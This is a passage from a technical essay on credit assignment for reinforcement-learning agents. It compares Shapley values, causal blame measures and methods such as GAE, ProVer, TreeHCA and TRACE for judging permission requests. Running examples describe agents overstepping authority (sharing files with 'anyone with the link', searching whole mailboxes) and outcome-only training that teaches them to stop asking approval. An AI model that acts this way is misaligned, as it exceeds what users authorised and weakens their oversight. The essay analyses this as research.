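That is a good argument for using the Shapley value as an accounting rule, but I would not call it the best method in general on this evidence, because equal shares hide what a developer needs to fix. If the leak needed both calls, blocking either one would have prevented it, but if either call was enough, the developer has to block both. Leave-one-out scores distinguish these cases, giving each call a 1 in the first and a 0 in the second. The Shapley value also takes a lot of computation. A run of 30 calls has more than a billion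 possible groups, so in practice developers have to estimate the value from a sample.

Training on the advantage follows neither rule. Suppose the agent makes the two calls independently, each with probability p. Each call then raises the chance of a leak by p if the leak needs both calls, and by 1 − p if either is enough. For an agent that makes each call 95% of the time, that is 0.95 per call in the first case and 0.05 in the second. So when either call is enough to cause the leak, training discourages each one less as the agent makes both more reliably.

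Triantafyllou and colleagues also show that an agent's Shapley blame can rise when its behaviour improves the result. They divide blame among agents according to how much better each group could have done. Suppose a worker agent asks a reviewer agent for access to a database, and the reviewer denies every request, so the worker's report scores 0. With access, the report would score 1. The worker could also write a thin report from public figures, which would score 0.2 whatever the reviewer does. The worker's Shapley blame is 0.1 if it asks for access and 0.4 if it writes the thin report, even though the thin report scores higher.

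Triantafyllou and colleagues consider this a defect, because blame should not discourage an agent from improving the result. Here it looks more like a merit, since the mistakes were the reviewer's. Their version of leave-one-out assigns the worker 0.2 blame for asking and 0 for the thin report, which would teach the worker to stop asking.

### Causes that make no difference

The traditional test for whether one event caused another, which goes back to David Hume, is whether the result would have happened without the event. Under this test, as with leave-one-out, neither of two calls counts as a cause if either alone would have been enough to produce the result.

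In *Causes and Explanations*, Halpern and Pearl describe two arsonists who each drop a match in a dry forest. In one version the fire needs both matches, and in the other a single match would do. Their definition makes each match a cause in both versions. It lets us suppose that the second match was never lit and then ask whether the fire depended on the first. It also limits what we may suppose, so that the imagined change doesn't interfere with the process that actually led to the fire. The core idea, as *Causality Without Causal Models* (2025) puts it, is that A causes B if, given some suitable further fact, B would not have happened without A.

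Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, turn this into a degree of responsibility, 1/(k + 1), where k is the smallest number of other changes needed before the result depends on the event. If a candidate wins 6–5, each supporter has responsibility 1. If the candidate wins 11–0, five other votes would have to change first, so each supporter has 1/6. For the two leaks, the three measures compare as follows:

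| Score for each call | Leave-one-out | Shapley value | Degree of responsibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leak needs both calls | 1 | ½ | 1 |
| Either call is enough | 0 | ½ | ½ |

The degree of responsibility never reaches zero for a real cause, and it still distinguishes between the two leaks. However, the scores don't add up to a fixed total. The measure also seems to match how people think. *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017), a review of research on explanation, describes an experiment in which it predicted people's judgements of responsibility within a group better than a simple counterfactual model did.

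All of these answers depend on what the analyst includes in the causal model. In an example that Chockler and Halpern discuss, Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's rock gets there first. Both throws are causes if the model contains only the throws and the broken bottle, but only Suzy's is if the model also includes which rock hit the bottle. Halpern and Hitchcock (2011), in *Actual Causation and the Art of Modeling*, accept that this makes judgements about actual causes partly subjective. For an agent, the choice is often about what to log. If the developer's model of a run leaves out sharing settings, the open link can't count as a cause.

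### Causing a bad result and being at fault

An action can cause harm without deserving blame. Chockler and Halpern define the degree of blame as the responsibility that the agent should have expected, given what it knew before acting. In one of their examples, ten marksmen shoot at a prisoner. Only one rifle has a live bullet, and nobody knows which. The marksman with the live bullet has responsibility 1 and the others have 0, but each of the ten has a degree of blame of 1/10.

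Judging an agent only by what it actually knew may be too lenient. Chockler and Halpern describe a doctor whose patient dies from a drug's side effects. The doctor didn't know about them, but they were well documented, so a lawyer could argue that the doctor should have known. Similarly, one could argue that an agent that makes a folder public without first listing its contents should have known what was in it.

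Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018), in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*, add the cost of doing something else. They compare action a with an alternative a′ as follows:

$$\text{blame}(a,a') = \max\big(0,\;P(\text{bad} \mid a)-P(\text{bad} \mid a')\big)\times\frac{N-\max(c(a')-c(a),\,0)}{N}$$

The probabilities are those the agent held, or should have held, before acting. The costs c include effort and danger, and N, which is larger than any of them, sets how much cost matters. The agent's overall blame is the highest value over all the alternatives. Praise depends on comparing the action with a default, since nobody deserves much credit for not doing something terrible.

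Judging people by what they expected can leave every member of a group with almost no blame for harm they caused together. In *Blameworthiness in Multi-Agent Settings*, Friedenberg and Halpern (2019) imagine 100 fishermen who empty a lake by overfishing, when ten would have been enough to empty it. Each correctly expects the others to overfish, so each has almost no individual blame. Friedenberg and Halpern therefore calculate the group's blame first, taking into account how hard it would have been to coordinate, and then divide that blame among the members using the Shapley value. The same problem could arise when agents in a group each widen access to a folder because the others already have.

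### When the user says no

Suppose the office agent properly asks for permission to send the report, the user refuses, and the agent stops. The client doesn't get the report, and the conversation gets a bad grade.

The request for permission contributed to the failure. With this user, the probability of a good grade was 0.8 if the agent sent the report without asking and 0 if it asked, so the request's contribution is −0.8. The refusal contributed just as much, because approval would also have given a 0.8 chance of a good grade. Leave-one-out assigns the full 0.8 of blame to each, and the Shapley value assigns 0.4 to each.

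Fault depends on what the agent could expect beforehand. Asking permission had a 28% chance of ending badly, compared with 20% for sending without asking, so the formula gives at most 0.08. But that figure comes from comparing the request with sending unasked, which the agent had no authority to do. Counting the breach of authority as a harm would reduce the 0.08, but it seems cleaner to compare the request only with actions the user had authorised. If the only other authorised choice at that point was not to send, which was certain to fail, the blame is zero.

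Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner don't restrict the alternatives in this way, so the restriction has to come from the permission rules. A request can still carry blame under this restriction. Suppose a vague "May I proceed?" gets approval half the time, while a request that names the file and the recipient gets approval 95% of the time. The chance of a bad grade is 60% after the vague request and 24% after the clear one. Both requests are authorised, so the blame for the vague one is the difference between these chances, 0.36.

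Zhang similarly distinguishes decision errors, gaps in the agent's information, and exploratory actions, in which the agent is right to look for information even if the immediate result is bad. A proper request for approval is an exploratory action in this sense. According to Zhang, most current methods don't make this distinction and assign credit by outcome alone.

The open link is the reverse case. If no stranger ever finds it, it causes no leak, so its responsibility for a leak is zero. But the agent could have expected some chance of a leak, so the agent bears some blame, like a marksman who didn't know his rifle held a blank. Judging whether the link was overreach doesn't require estimating that chance, because overreach depends only on what the user authorised.

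## Estimating an action's contribution by comparing runs

Developers usually have to estimate an action's contribution from a limited number of runs. The request for approval is a useful test case, because in the example from the last section we know the right answer. With a user who refuses one request in ten, asking leads to a good grade with probability 0.72, and sending without asking with probability 0.80. If the agent asks in half of its runs, the value just before the decision is 0.76 and the advantage of asking is −0.04. (The methods in this section all take the grade as given, even though this one ignores whether the user authorised the email.)

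### Learned value estimates

One family of methods trains a critic, the model that predicts the value of each state in PPO. It needs only finished runs and their grades. The critic makes a prediction before and after each action, and the difference is called the temporal-difference error:

$$\delta_t = r_t + \gamma V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t)$$

Here r_t is the reward at step t, and it is zero until the final grade arrives. The discount factor γ is 1 or slightly less, and a value below 1 makes later rewards count for less.

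Suppose the critic is accurate and γ is 1. It predicts 0.76 before the decision, 0.80 after the user approves, and 0 after a refusal. Nine out of ten requests get +0.04, and the tenth gets −0.76. The average of −0.04 is correct, but the figure for any single run mostly reflects the user's answer.

Real critics make mistakes, so most methods don't rely on a single difference. Generalized advantage estimation (GAE) adds the later errors with shrinking weights:

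$$\hat{A}_t = \sum_{l \ge 0} (\gamma\lambda)^l\,\delta_{t+l}$$

With λ = 0, the request's credit is only the change in the critic's prediction right after it. With λ and γ both equal to 1, the predictions in between cancel out, and the credit is the final grade minus the critic's prediction before the request, which brings back the noise from the attachment. Values of λ between 0 and 1 reduce this noise but let some of the critic's errors into the estimate.

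Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *VETTA*, apply GAE at two scales. One output of their critic predicts the value before each turn, and another predicts it before each token. This could matter for permissions, since the overreach in a sharing call may lie in a single argument, such as "anyone with the link", while the rest of the call is fine. For token j of turn k, the method computes

$$\hat{A}_{k,j} = \hat{A}^{\text{turn}}_k + \alpha\left(\hat{A}^{\text{token}}_{k,j} - \text{mean}_k\right)$$

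where mean_k is the average token advantage in that turn and α sets how much the differences between tokens count. Because of the subtraction, the tokens of a turn average exactly the turn's own credit.

Chen and colleagues trained small Qwen models on four simulated tasks and measured the share that the agent completed:

| Task and model size | GRPO | Best other PPO version | VETTA |
|---|---|---|---|
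| Household chores (ALFWorld), 7B | 77.6% | 94.3% | 95.5% |
| Online shopping (WebShop), 7B | 66.1% | 74.8% | 76.0% |
| Science tasks (ScienceWorld), 7B | 38.1% | 50.7% | 52.2% |
| Box-pushing puzzle, 3B | 28.7% | 78.1% | 84.9% |

The GRPO figures for chores and shopping come from an earlier paper. The gains over the other PPO versions are small except on the puzzle. The reported spreads come from repeated tests of one trained model, so they don't show how much results would vary between training runs. Subtracting the mean seems to matter. On shopping with a 1.5B model, adding the two advantages without subtracting the mean gave 55.0%, compared with 72.8% with the subtraction.

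A critic normally adds a lot of computation, but this one may need much less. On the household tasks, keeping only the first two of its 28 layers cut the median time spent on the critic from 152 seconds per training step to 20, and the agent did slightly better than with the full critic.

The weak point is the critic's accuracy. VETTA sets both γ and λ to 0.95 between turns, so an unexpected result twenty turns later counts toward an action's credit at only about 13% of its full size. Credit for an early permission call, such as opening a folder, therefore depends largely on whether the critic predicted the consequences. The critic can learn to predict them only from runs that contain such calls, and from what the transcripts record about them.

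*Knowing When to Ask* (2026) estimates values at fewer points: when the model calls a tool, when it takes in the result, and when it commits to an answer. "Ask" in the title means calling a tool, not asking a user.

### Restarting a run from the middle

A developer can avoid the critic's errors by going back to a point in the run and letting the agent finish from there several times. The share of these runs that get good grades is a direct estimate of the value at that point.

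According to Zhang, VinePPO, a 2025 method for mathematics problems, samples several continuations from intermediate points of a written solution and uses their average grade in place of the critic's prediction. Mathematics suits this approach because there are no files or users to restore. The computation grows with the number of points, though. Sampling eight continuations from each call in a 50-call run would require 400 extra partial runs.

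Jung, Ramesh and colleagues (2026), in *Targeting Pivotal Decisions for Credit Assignment in Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, save most of this cost by testing one short stretch of a run. Their method, ProVer, starts with eight runs of the same task and continues only if between one and three of them succeeded. It then works as follows:

1. A judge model reads the shortest successful run, compares it with the failures, and picks up to four consecutive turns that seem to have made the difference.
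2. The program restores the environment just before and just after those turns, and the agent finishes the task eight times from each point.
3. If the success rate is higher from the later point, the program adds the difference to the GRPO advantage of every token in those turns. Otherwise it changes nothing.

The judge model decides only where to look, and the new runs supply the number. Jung and colleagues trained two Qwen3.5 models on household tasks, shopping and answering questions with a search tool. The average scores were:

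| Method | 2B model | 4B model |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 54.1 | 60.1 |
| GRPO with an equal number of extra runs | 53.6 | 59.8 |
| Restarts at fixed points (SPO-chain) | 50.5 | 60.6 |
| Judge model's labels used directly as credit (CriticSearch) | 54.3 | 62.3 |
| ProVer | 59.4 | 64.4 |

The second row rules out the explanation that ProVer simply had more runs to learn from. The choice of turns also matters. When the researchers picked turns at random instead of using the judge model, the 4B model averaged 59.7, no better than plain GRPO. Using the more capable GPT-5.4 as the judge produced weaker agents on all three tasks than using GPT-5.4-mini. ProVer generated 2.4% to 16.8% more text than GRPO, depending on the task, and its judge model cost 4 to 11 cents per training step.

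ProVer's bonus is biased upwards, as Jung and colleagues acknowledge, because the method keeps positive differences and discards negative ones. If the chosen turns have no effect and the agent succeeds half of the time from either point, eight continuations from each will still produce a positive difference in about 40% of cases. The average bonus across all cases will be about 0.10 when it should be zero.

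A request for approval would cause a more serious error. The point "just after" a turn includes the tool's response, which for a request is the user's answer. The paper's derivation assumes that the chosen turns always lead to the same state, which is reasonable for a search tool but not for a user, who can say yes or no. ProVer examines only successful runs, and in our example the user said yes in every successful run that included a request. It would compare 0.80 after the approval with 0.76 before the request and get +0.04, which is the right size but has the wrong sign. The critic avoids this error because it also learns from the runs with refusals.

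### Sixteen continuations on each side

To measure the effect of the request itself, the developer has to restore the run after the agent has asked but before the user has answered, and have a simulated user answer again each time. Suppose the agent finishes the task 16 times from just before the request and 16 times from just after it. If 11 of the first 16 runs get good grades (0.6875) and 13 of the second 16 do (0.8125), asking appears to raise the share of good grades by 0.125.

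Jung and colleagues give the variance of such a difference, and its square root is the standard error:

$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{0.6875 \times 0.3125 + 0.8125 \times 0.1875}{16}} \approx 0.15$$

Two standard errors either way give a range from about −0.18 to +0.43, which includes both the true value of −0.04 and values that would make asking very helpful. If the developer repeated the experiment many times, asking would appear to help in about a third of the repetitions.

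Reducing the standard error to 0.02, half the size of the true effect, would take 960 continuations from each point for one request in one run.

Part of the difficulty is that the agent asks in half of the continuations from the earlier point, which dilutes the comparison. If the developer makes the agent ask in one set of continuations and send without asking in the other, the true difference is −0.08, and 226 continuations of each kind are enough for the same relative precision. The dilution is worse if the agent already asks 95% of the time, because the values before and after the request then differ by only 0.004.

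Sixteen continuations are enough to detect large effects. The true difference between making the request and not sending the report at all is +0.72, more than six standard errors from zero. Restarting runs could identify a permission decision that usually determines whether the task succeeds, but detecting whether a routine request lowers the success rate by a few percentage points would take many more continuations.

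### Different actions from the same point

When several runs of a task in ordinary training reach the same state and the agent takes different actions from there, a developer can compare the grades that followed. GiGPO, a variant of GRPO, does this without extra runs. It finds states that recur within a group of runs, compares the discounted rewards that followed each action taken there, and adds the result to the run's overall advantage.

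This would remove the false blame in the earlier example of the outdated contact list. Among the runs with an outdated list, asking and not asking both have a 20% success rate, so GiGPO would assign no blame to asking. It would not remove chance differences within a small group.

GiGPO depends on states recurring, which may explain its uneven results. With 7B models, the VETTA paper lists it at 90.2% on household tasks, where an agent often returns to the same room, against 77.6% for GRPO. In tests by Jung and colleagues, GiGPO's average was 1.5 points above GRPO's with the smaller model and slightly below it with the larger one. On long web searches, where two runs seldom retrieve the same pages in the same order, Tao, Peng and colleagues (2026) found in *TRACE* that GiGPO did worse than GRPO with both of their models.

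GiGPO can treat two moments as the same state when they look alike in the environment but have different histories, and the history can determine whether the agent must ask permission. For example, the files and the screen may be identical in two runs even though the user said "check with me before you send anything" at the start of only one. Comparing those runs would treat a required request for permission as equivalent to an optional one.

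*SALT* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses a stricter match. Two steps count as the same only if their recent history, action and result all match. Matching steps share the average of their runs' advantages, and a step without a match keeps its own run's advantage. One of the paper's tests used AppWorld, a set of simulated apps for email, payments, files and other everyday uses. There, SALT raised the share of tasks a 32B model completed from 61.5% to 66.2% on the standard test and from 36.3% to 36.8% on the harder one. In our batch of eight report runs, where three of the four runs with a request went badly by chance, SALT would still give each request −0.25.

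*Self-Credit* (Yin, Yin and colleagues, 2026) lets the agent help select which turns get extra credit or blame. When a long run fills up the model's working context, the agent writes a summary and cites the earlier turns that provided important evidence. In a successful run, cited turns get extra credit. The extra credit is larger if at least two successful runs and no failed ones cite a similar turn, and it disappears if a failed run cites it too. A turn can get extra blame if at least two failed runs and no successful ones cite it.

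On BrowseComp-Plus, a test of difficult searches in a fixed set of documents, this method beat the strongest other training method by 8.5 percentage points with an 8B model and 5.6 with a 32B model. Comparing runs also protects against an agent that cites everything to collect credit. However, an approval request normally provides no evidence for the answer, so the agent would have little reason to cite it, and the request would get the same credit as under GRPO.

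### Growing a tree of alternatives

If the runs don't share a state, the developer can return to an earlier point in one run and have the agent try a different action. This produces a tree of runs that start the same way but get different grades, and the developer's main decision is where to branch.

Mukherjee, Carleton and colleagues (2026), in *TREEHCA*, make that decision with an idea from 2019 called hindsight credit assignment. It asks how much more often an action appears in successful runs than in runs generally:

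$$\rho(s,a) = \frac{P(a \mid s, \text{success})}{\pi(a \mid s)} = \frac{Q(s,a)}{V(s)}$$

The second equality follows from Bayes' rule. In our example, the agent asks in 50% of all runs but in only 47.4% of the well-graded ones, because 0.5 × 0.72 / 0.76 = 0.474. The ratio of the second share to the first is 0.947. Multiplying it by the value, 0.76, gives 0.72, so the advantage is again −0.04.

Exact ratios are hard to obtain for a language model because the same history rarely occurs twice. TreeHCA instead uses a score that requires the correct answer. It measures the probability the model assigns to that answer before and after each turn. If the probability falls, the method treats the turn as a likely mistake.

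TreeHCA starts the tree for each question with 10 complete runs. It picks the six turns with the lowest scores, goes back to just before each one, tries several alternatives, and continues one of them to the end. It then repeats this process once. TreeHCA is more likely to continue alternatives with higher scores, so high-scoring branches are overrepresented in the tree. It corrects for this by weighting each branch by the inverse of its score when it averages the final grades back towards the root. If two branches have scores of 2 and 1, their weights are one third and two thirds.

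Mukherjee and colleagues prove that inverse weighting is exact for an alternative drawn in this way. Inverse weighting is approximate in the finished tree, because the score is a proxy for the true ratio and the tree also keeps the original turns.

They tested the method on seven sets of questions that an agent answers by searching Wikipedia. The table shows the percentage of exactly correct answers, with multi-step questions and single-step questions averaged separately:

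| Model and questions | GRPO | Best other method | TreeHCA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, multi-step | 46.0 | 47.6 | 48.5 |
| Qwen3-8B, multi-step | 48.0 | 48.6 | 50.3 |
| Qwen3-4B, single-step | 55.0 | 55.6 | 56.4 |
| Qwen3-8B, single-step | 56.3 | 57.9 | 58.8 |

The researchers trained TreeHCA three times for the multi-step questions, which few of these papers do. Its leads over the best other method, 0.9 points for the smaller model and 1.6 for the larger one, are not much larger than the standard deviations between runs, which were 0.75 and 1.27 points. Training took 9–11% longer than with AT²PO, another tree-based method.

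### Sharing out the final grade

The remaining methods leave the runs as they are and divide the final grade among the steps. RUDDER, from 2019, trains a second model to predict the final grade from an unfinished run. Each step gets the amount by which it changes the prediction:

$$c_t = \hat{R}(s_{0:t}) - \hat{R}(s_{0:t-1})$$

If the prediction stays at 0.8 through the request for approval and drops to 0 when the agent attaches last year's report, that action gets all the blame. The credits always add up to the difference between the last prediction and the first.

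RUDDER can also blame an action for a problem that the action only reveals. In the example of the outdated contact list, if the log shows that the list is outdated, the prediction falls from 0.5 to 0.2 at that point, and a later request doesn't change it. But if the log omits this, the request is the first sign of the problem. Only 32% of the runs with a request end well, so the prediction falls from 0.5 to 0.32 when the agent asks, and the request gets a credit of −0.18.

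A simpler approach is regression on whole-run grades, which Efroni, Merlis and Mannor analysed for reinforcement learning. They assume that the final score is a sum of unseen rewards for the individual steps. With enough runs, a developer can then recover those rewards by least squares, the standard method of fitting a line to data:

$$R_i \approx b + \sum_j w_j\,n_{ij}$$

Here n_ij is the number of steps of type j in run i, and w_j is the estimated contribution of that type.

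In the batch of eight report runs, the estimates depend heavily on which step types the developer lists. If the list contains only the request for approval, the request's estimated contribution is −0.5, because one in four runs with a request went well, while three in four without one did. If the developer also records whether the attachment was right, the estimated contribution from the same eight runs is exactly 1 for the right attachment and exactly 0 for the request.

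This is easy enough to try on any set of logs, but it has two weaknesses. Regression can't separate steps that always occur together, so if the agent always asks before it sends, the request and the sending share one estimate. It also assumes that contributions add up. For the leak that needs both an open link and a public post, if all four combinations of the two are equally common, the regression gives each call half a leak and predicts a quarter of a leak from a run with only one of them, although such a run leaks nothing.

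### Crediting calls that bring the answer closer

TRACE, the method by Tao and colleagues, replaces RUDDER's trained predictor with a fixed copy of the starting model and, like TreeHCA's score, uses the known answer. After each tool call, it computes ℓ, the average log-probability that the copy gives to the tokens of the correct answer. The distance still to go is d = −ℓ + 0.1, and the credit for a call is

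$$\delta_k = \log\frac{d_k}{d_{k+1}}$$

A call that halves the distance gets log 2, or about 0.69, and a call that leaves it unchanged gets 0. The total depends only on the first and last distances, so an agent can't raise it by adding useless calls.

A search often becomes useful only when the agent opens one of the results. TRACE therefore gives each call a weighted average of its own credit and that of the next two calls, with weights in the ratio 1 : 0.8 : 0.64. It multiplies this average by 0.2 and adds it to the ordinary GRPO advantage. Calls near the end also get an extra share of the final result.

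Tao and colleagues trained two Qwen3 models on artificial search questions, allowing up to 60 tool calls per run. The accuracy on BrowseComp-Plus was:

| Model | Before training | GRPO | GSPO, a variant of GRPO | TRACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 7.2% | 30.0% | 29.7% | 35.6% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 8.4% | 36.4% | 39.7% | 42.6% |

TRACE averaged 34.0% with the smaller model and 38.1% with the larger across BrowseComp-Plus and three open-web tests, compared with 29.5% and 32.5% for GRPO. The form of the credit made some difference. When the credit was the plain change in log-probability, the smaller model scored 32.4% on BrowseComp-Plus. These comparisons rest on single training runs.

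TRACE credits calls for the information they provide about the answer, which is a problem for permission decisions. A request for permission gets roughly zero credit of its own, because a user's "yes, go ahead" contains no information about the answer. If a productive call comes right after the request, the averaging gives the request a share of that call's credit, whether or not it was necessary. An agent that searches somebody's whole mailbox when the calendar would have been enough gets at least as much credit as one that used the narrower tool, provided that both find the answer. If the mailbox contains an extra clue, the agent that searched it gets more.

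### Why permission calls are hard to compare

A run in a simulated shop can be restarted by loading a saved state, but a real email can't be unsent, and closing an open link doesn't retrieve files that somebody has already copied. TreeHCA also carries out every alternative it evaluates, including those it then discards. Some of those would be overreach in a real workspace, so this kind of comparison should be run in a sandbox.

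A sandbox needs a simulated user, and the results can depend heavily on how often that user says yes. In our example, asking lowers the chance of a good grade by 0.8 times the refusal rate, compared with sending unasked:

| Share of requests approved | Contribution of asking |
|---|---|
| 100% | 0 |
| 97%, Anthropic's figure for Claude Code | −0.024 |
| 93%, an Anthropic figure that Tu and Tu cite | −0.056 |
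| 90%, the example | −0.080 |
| 70% | −0.240 |

Running more continuations makes the estimate more precise, but it doesn't correct the error that arises when the simulated user behaves differently from real users. The simulated user needs to match real users in which requests it refuses, as well as in how often it approves them. If real users mostly refuse the requests that would have ended badly, a simulated user who refuses equally often but at random makes asking look worse than it is.

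Clarifying questions are easier to simulate than requests for permission, because there is a fact to find out. *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* (2026) trains agents with a fixed simulated user who knows what the question was really about, and it rewards each turn separately. It is harder to specify in advance whether somebody will accept a risk.

If an agent almost never asks for permission, ordinary runs contain too few requests to compare, and branching doesn't help much. If the agent asks 1% of the time, drawing two alternatives at a branching point, as in TreeHCA's illustration, produces a request only about 2% of the time. The developer can force requests in the sandbox, but an agent that seldom asks may ask badly, and its requests would then lower the grade.

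*When to Ask, When to Answer* (2026) found this with questions about ambiguous references. Before training, the model asked at the wrong times and received less reward than if it had never asked, so accurate credit would have taught it to stop asking. The paper's solution was to teach the model by imitation first, then train a small separate component to choose between asking and answering.

VETTA, ProVer, TreeHCA and TRACE were tested mainly on search, shopping, household tasks, science tasks and a puzzle. None of these tests measures whether an agent asked for approval when it should have or stayed within its authority. AppWorld comes closest to office work, but SALT's results on it count completed tasks.

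Newer work does train agents on permissions, but without comparing runs in this way. In *Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning for Executable Terminal and MCP Agents*, Tu and Tu (2026) give each run a single reward that includes a penalty for excess authority, and use Dr. GRPO to apply it to every action. The best of their three trained models completed 98.5% of test runs successfully and within its authority, up from 64.4% before training. At least on these artificial tasks, giving every action in a run the same credit was good enough once the reward included that penalty.

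*From Procedures to Permissions* (2026) argues that finished runs are poor evidence about permissions. A log records which files an agent opened but not which ones it needed. In the paper, a main agent decides what its helper agents may access. The researchers took the correct permissions from written procedures that list the tools and files for each step, then trained the main agent on examples of good decisions.

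With a 35B model, task completion rose from 45.0% to 56.6%, and the precision of file permissions rose from 35.4% to 59.5%. Precision falls when the agent grants access that a helper doesn't need. Training the same model on either of two existing collections of agent runs also raised completion slightly, to 48.1% or 46.5%, but lowered precision to 22.4% or 24.1%.

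## Grading the steps instead of the result

The methods so far work back from the final grade to the calls. A developer can also grade each call directly, which is called process supervision. This removes much of the guesswork about which calls affected the result. But somebody has to decide what counts as a good call, and any mistake in that decision directly affects training.

### Right answers from wrong steps

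Researchers first compared process and outcome supervision on school mathematics. In *Solving Math Word Problems with Process- and Outcome-Based Feedback*, Uesato and colleagues (2022) trained a large language model on word problems and measured two error rates. Final-answer error is the share of problems the model answered incorrectly. Trace error is the share of correct answers whose written solution contains a step human annotators marked wrong.

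| How the model learned | Final-answer error | Trace error |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning on final answers alone | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| Imitating worked solutions written by people | 22.3% | 11.4% |

The two models got almost the same number of answers right. But when the outcome-trained model got the right answer, its solution contained a wrong step about one time in five, compared with one in nine for the other model.

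Trace error in math is similar to an agent earning a good grade by overstepping its permissions. In the patient-care test by Vasudevan and colleagues, 28% of the runs that achieved every required outcome also broke a procedural rule.

Uesato and colleagues did better still with reward models, which learn to predict grades. An outcome reward model predicts whether the final answer is right, and a process reward model predicts whether each step is right. The lowest final-answer error fell to 12.7%, from 16.8% in earlier work, and the lowest trace error fell from 14.0% to 3.4%. Outcome reward models also greatly reduced trace error, even though they were trained without step labels.

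That finding probably doesn't carry over to permissions. In arithmetic, a wrong step usually makes the answer wrong, so final answers contain a lot of information about the steps. But an open link doesn't harm anything the client notices, so training a reward model on client satisfaction doesn't teach it to penalize open links.

In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman and colleagues (2023) at OpenAI used harder competition problems and far more labels. People gave about 800,000 labels to the steps of 75,000 solutions, marking each step positive, negative or neutral and stopping at the first mistake. The researchers used these labels to train a process reward model, not the model that solved the problems. The reward model then picked the best of 1,860 attempted solutions to each of 500 problems. Its picks were right 78.2% of the time, against 72.4% for an outcome reward model and 69.6% for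 taking the most common answer. The two reward models had different training data, but smaller experiments with matched data also favoured step labels.

### Where step labels come from

Few developers can pay for 800,000 human labels. *Math-Shepherd* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2024) replaces the annotators with a model that finishes the problem several times from each step of a solution. A step's "hard" label is 1 if at least one continuation reaches the right answer, and its "soft" label is the share that do. Training with these labels raised a 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy from 77.9% to 84.1% on school problems and from 28.6% to 33.0% on competition problems.

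These labels are estimates of value, like those from restarting a run in the middle, so they leave out whatever the final grade leaves out. In the report task, with eight continuations, sending without asking and asking first would both almost certainly get a hard label of 1. The soft labels would be about 0.80 for sending without asking and 0.72 for asking first, so training on these more informative labels would teach the agent not to ask.

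Labels can also come from a reference run, a recorded example of how to do the task. Qu, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *MatchTIR*, compare each of the agent's tool calls with each call in the reference. If the tools differ, the score is 0. If they are the same, it is

$$S = \frac{1 + S_{\text{names}} + S_{\text{values}}}{2 + n}$$

where n is the number of parameters in the reference call, S_names is the overlap between the two sets of parameter names (from 0 to 1), and S_values is the number of reference parameters to which the agent gave exactly the right value.

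An agent could collect these scores by repeating a good call, so the method limits the matches. Hard matching pairs each call with at most one reference call, choosing the pairs that give the highest total score, and unmatched calls get zero or a penalty. Soft matching lets several calls share the credit for one reference call. Training then adds together two advantages for each turn, one for the whole run and one for the rewards from that turn onwards.

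Hard matching did better, averaging 36.1 across three tests of tool use with a 4-billion-parameter model and 39.9 with an 8-billion-parameter one. GRPO averaged 31.3 and 34.9, and the strongest competing method averaged 33.8 and 36.6.

However, the formula can give too much credit to a call that gets a permission wrong. Suppose the reference call shares the data folder with three parameters: the folder, the client's address and a view-only role. The agent gets the folder and the role right but shares with "anyone with the link" instead of the client's address. The call still earns (1 + 1 + 2) / 5 = 0.8 of full credit. The formula also gives no credit for requesting approval if the person who wrote the reference run didn't think to include a request.

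A reward model can learn to grade tool calls without a reference for each task. In *Empowering LLM Tool Invocation with Tool-call Reward Model*, Ma, Yang and colleagues (2026) had a strong language model read finished runs and give every call a 0 or 1 for necessity and for quality. A call was necessary if it made substantive progress towards the goal, and it passed on quality if the agent used the tool correctly, with reasonable parameters. Each call's label was the product of the two marks. A reward model with 3 billion parameters learned to predict this label from 10,000 labelled runs.

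Adding these predictions to the reward for the final answer helped in every comparison on search questions, though not by much:

| Model and method | Final answer only | With tool-call rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B, PPO | 32.8% | 34.9% |
| Qwen2.5-3B, GRPO | 42.3% | 43.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, PPO | 37.9% | 40.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, GRPO | 46.9% | 48.6% |

These labels would suit permission decisions badly. A clear, well-timed request for approval might get 1 for quality, but a labeller could easily decide that it made no progress, making the product 0. Searching the whole mailbox for one meeting time makes progress and uses the tool correctly, so it gets 1. A developer would need to add a label for whether each step was authorised, and the labeller would need to know what the user had authorised.

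### Mixing step grades with the final grade

Most of these methods keep the final grade and add step grades to it, and how they add them makes a considerable difference. *Reinforcing Multi-Turn Reasoning in LLM Agents via Fine-Grained Reward Structure* (Wei, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) compared three arrangements on a two-turn task, a search followed by an answer. The step rewards depended on whether the search tool ran properly and whether its results contained the answer.

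| Reward in GRPO training | Tool use (out of 0.2) | Exactly correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Final result only | 0 | 0% |
| Step rewards merged into one total | 0.2 | 33.5% |
| Separate reward for each turn | 0.2 | 50.1% |

The model with only a final reward stopped using the search tool, and its training collapsed. The other two comparisons are more instructive, because merging the rewards keeps the information but spreads it evenly over the run. Putting each reward on the turn that earned it gained almost 17 percentage points. (The separate version also rescales step and final rewards independently, so where the reward goes isn't the only difference.)

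For turn k of a run with K turns, the separate version computes

$$\hat{A}_k = \sum_{l=k}^{K-1} \alpha^{\,l-k} A^{\text{step}}_l + \alpha^{K-k} A^{\text{final}}$$

The method computes each step's advantage by comparing several actions tried from the same state, and α sets how much later rewards count. The number of runs grows exponentially with the number of turns. With G alternatives per turn and K turns, the method needs G^(K−1) runs, so eight alternatives over five turns would take 4,096.

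PPO avoids this growth because its critic supplies the comparison. Wei and colleagues used PPO for longer searches, with a judge model grading each turn. Across seven sets of questions, the share of correct answers was 44.7% with separate turn rewards, 43.2% with only a final reward, and 42.9% with merged rewards. The 42.9% figure comes from an earlier paper. The gain in correct answers was small, but compliance with format instructions rose from 89.5% with only a final reward to 99.9% with separate turn rewards.

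The weight on the step grades would matter a lot for permissions. In the report task, a step reward for asking has to exceed the 0.08 in good grades that asking loses, or the agent still does better by not asking. With PPO, Ma and colleagues multiply their tool-call scores by 0.05. At that weight, even a perfect score for the request leaves asking 0.03 behind not asking. If the user refused three requests in ten, the step reward would have to exceed 0.24. The right size depends on how often users refuse, which is one reason some researchers design rewards specifically for permission decisions.

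### The case for grading outcomes

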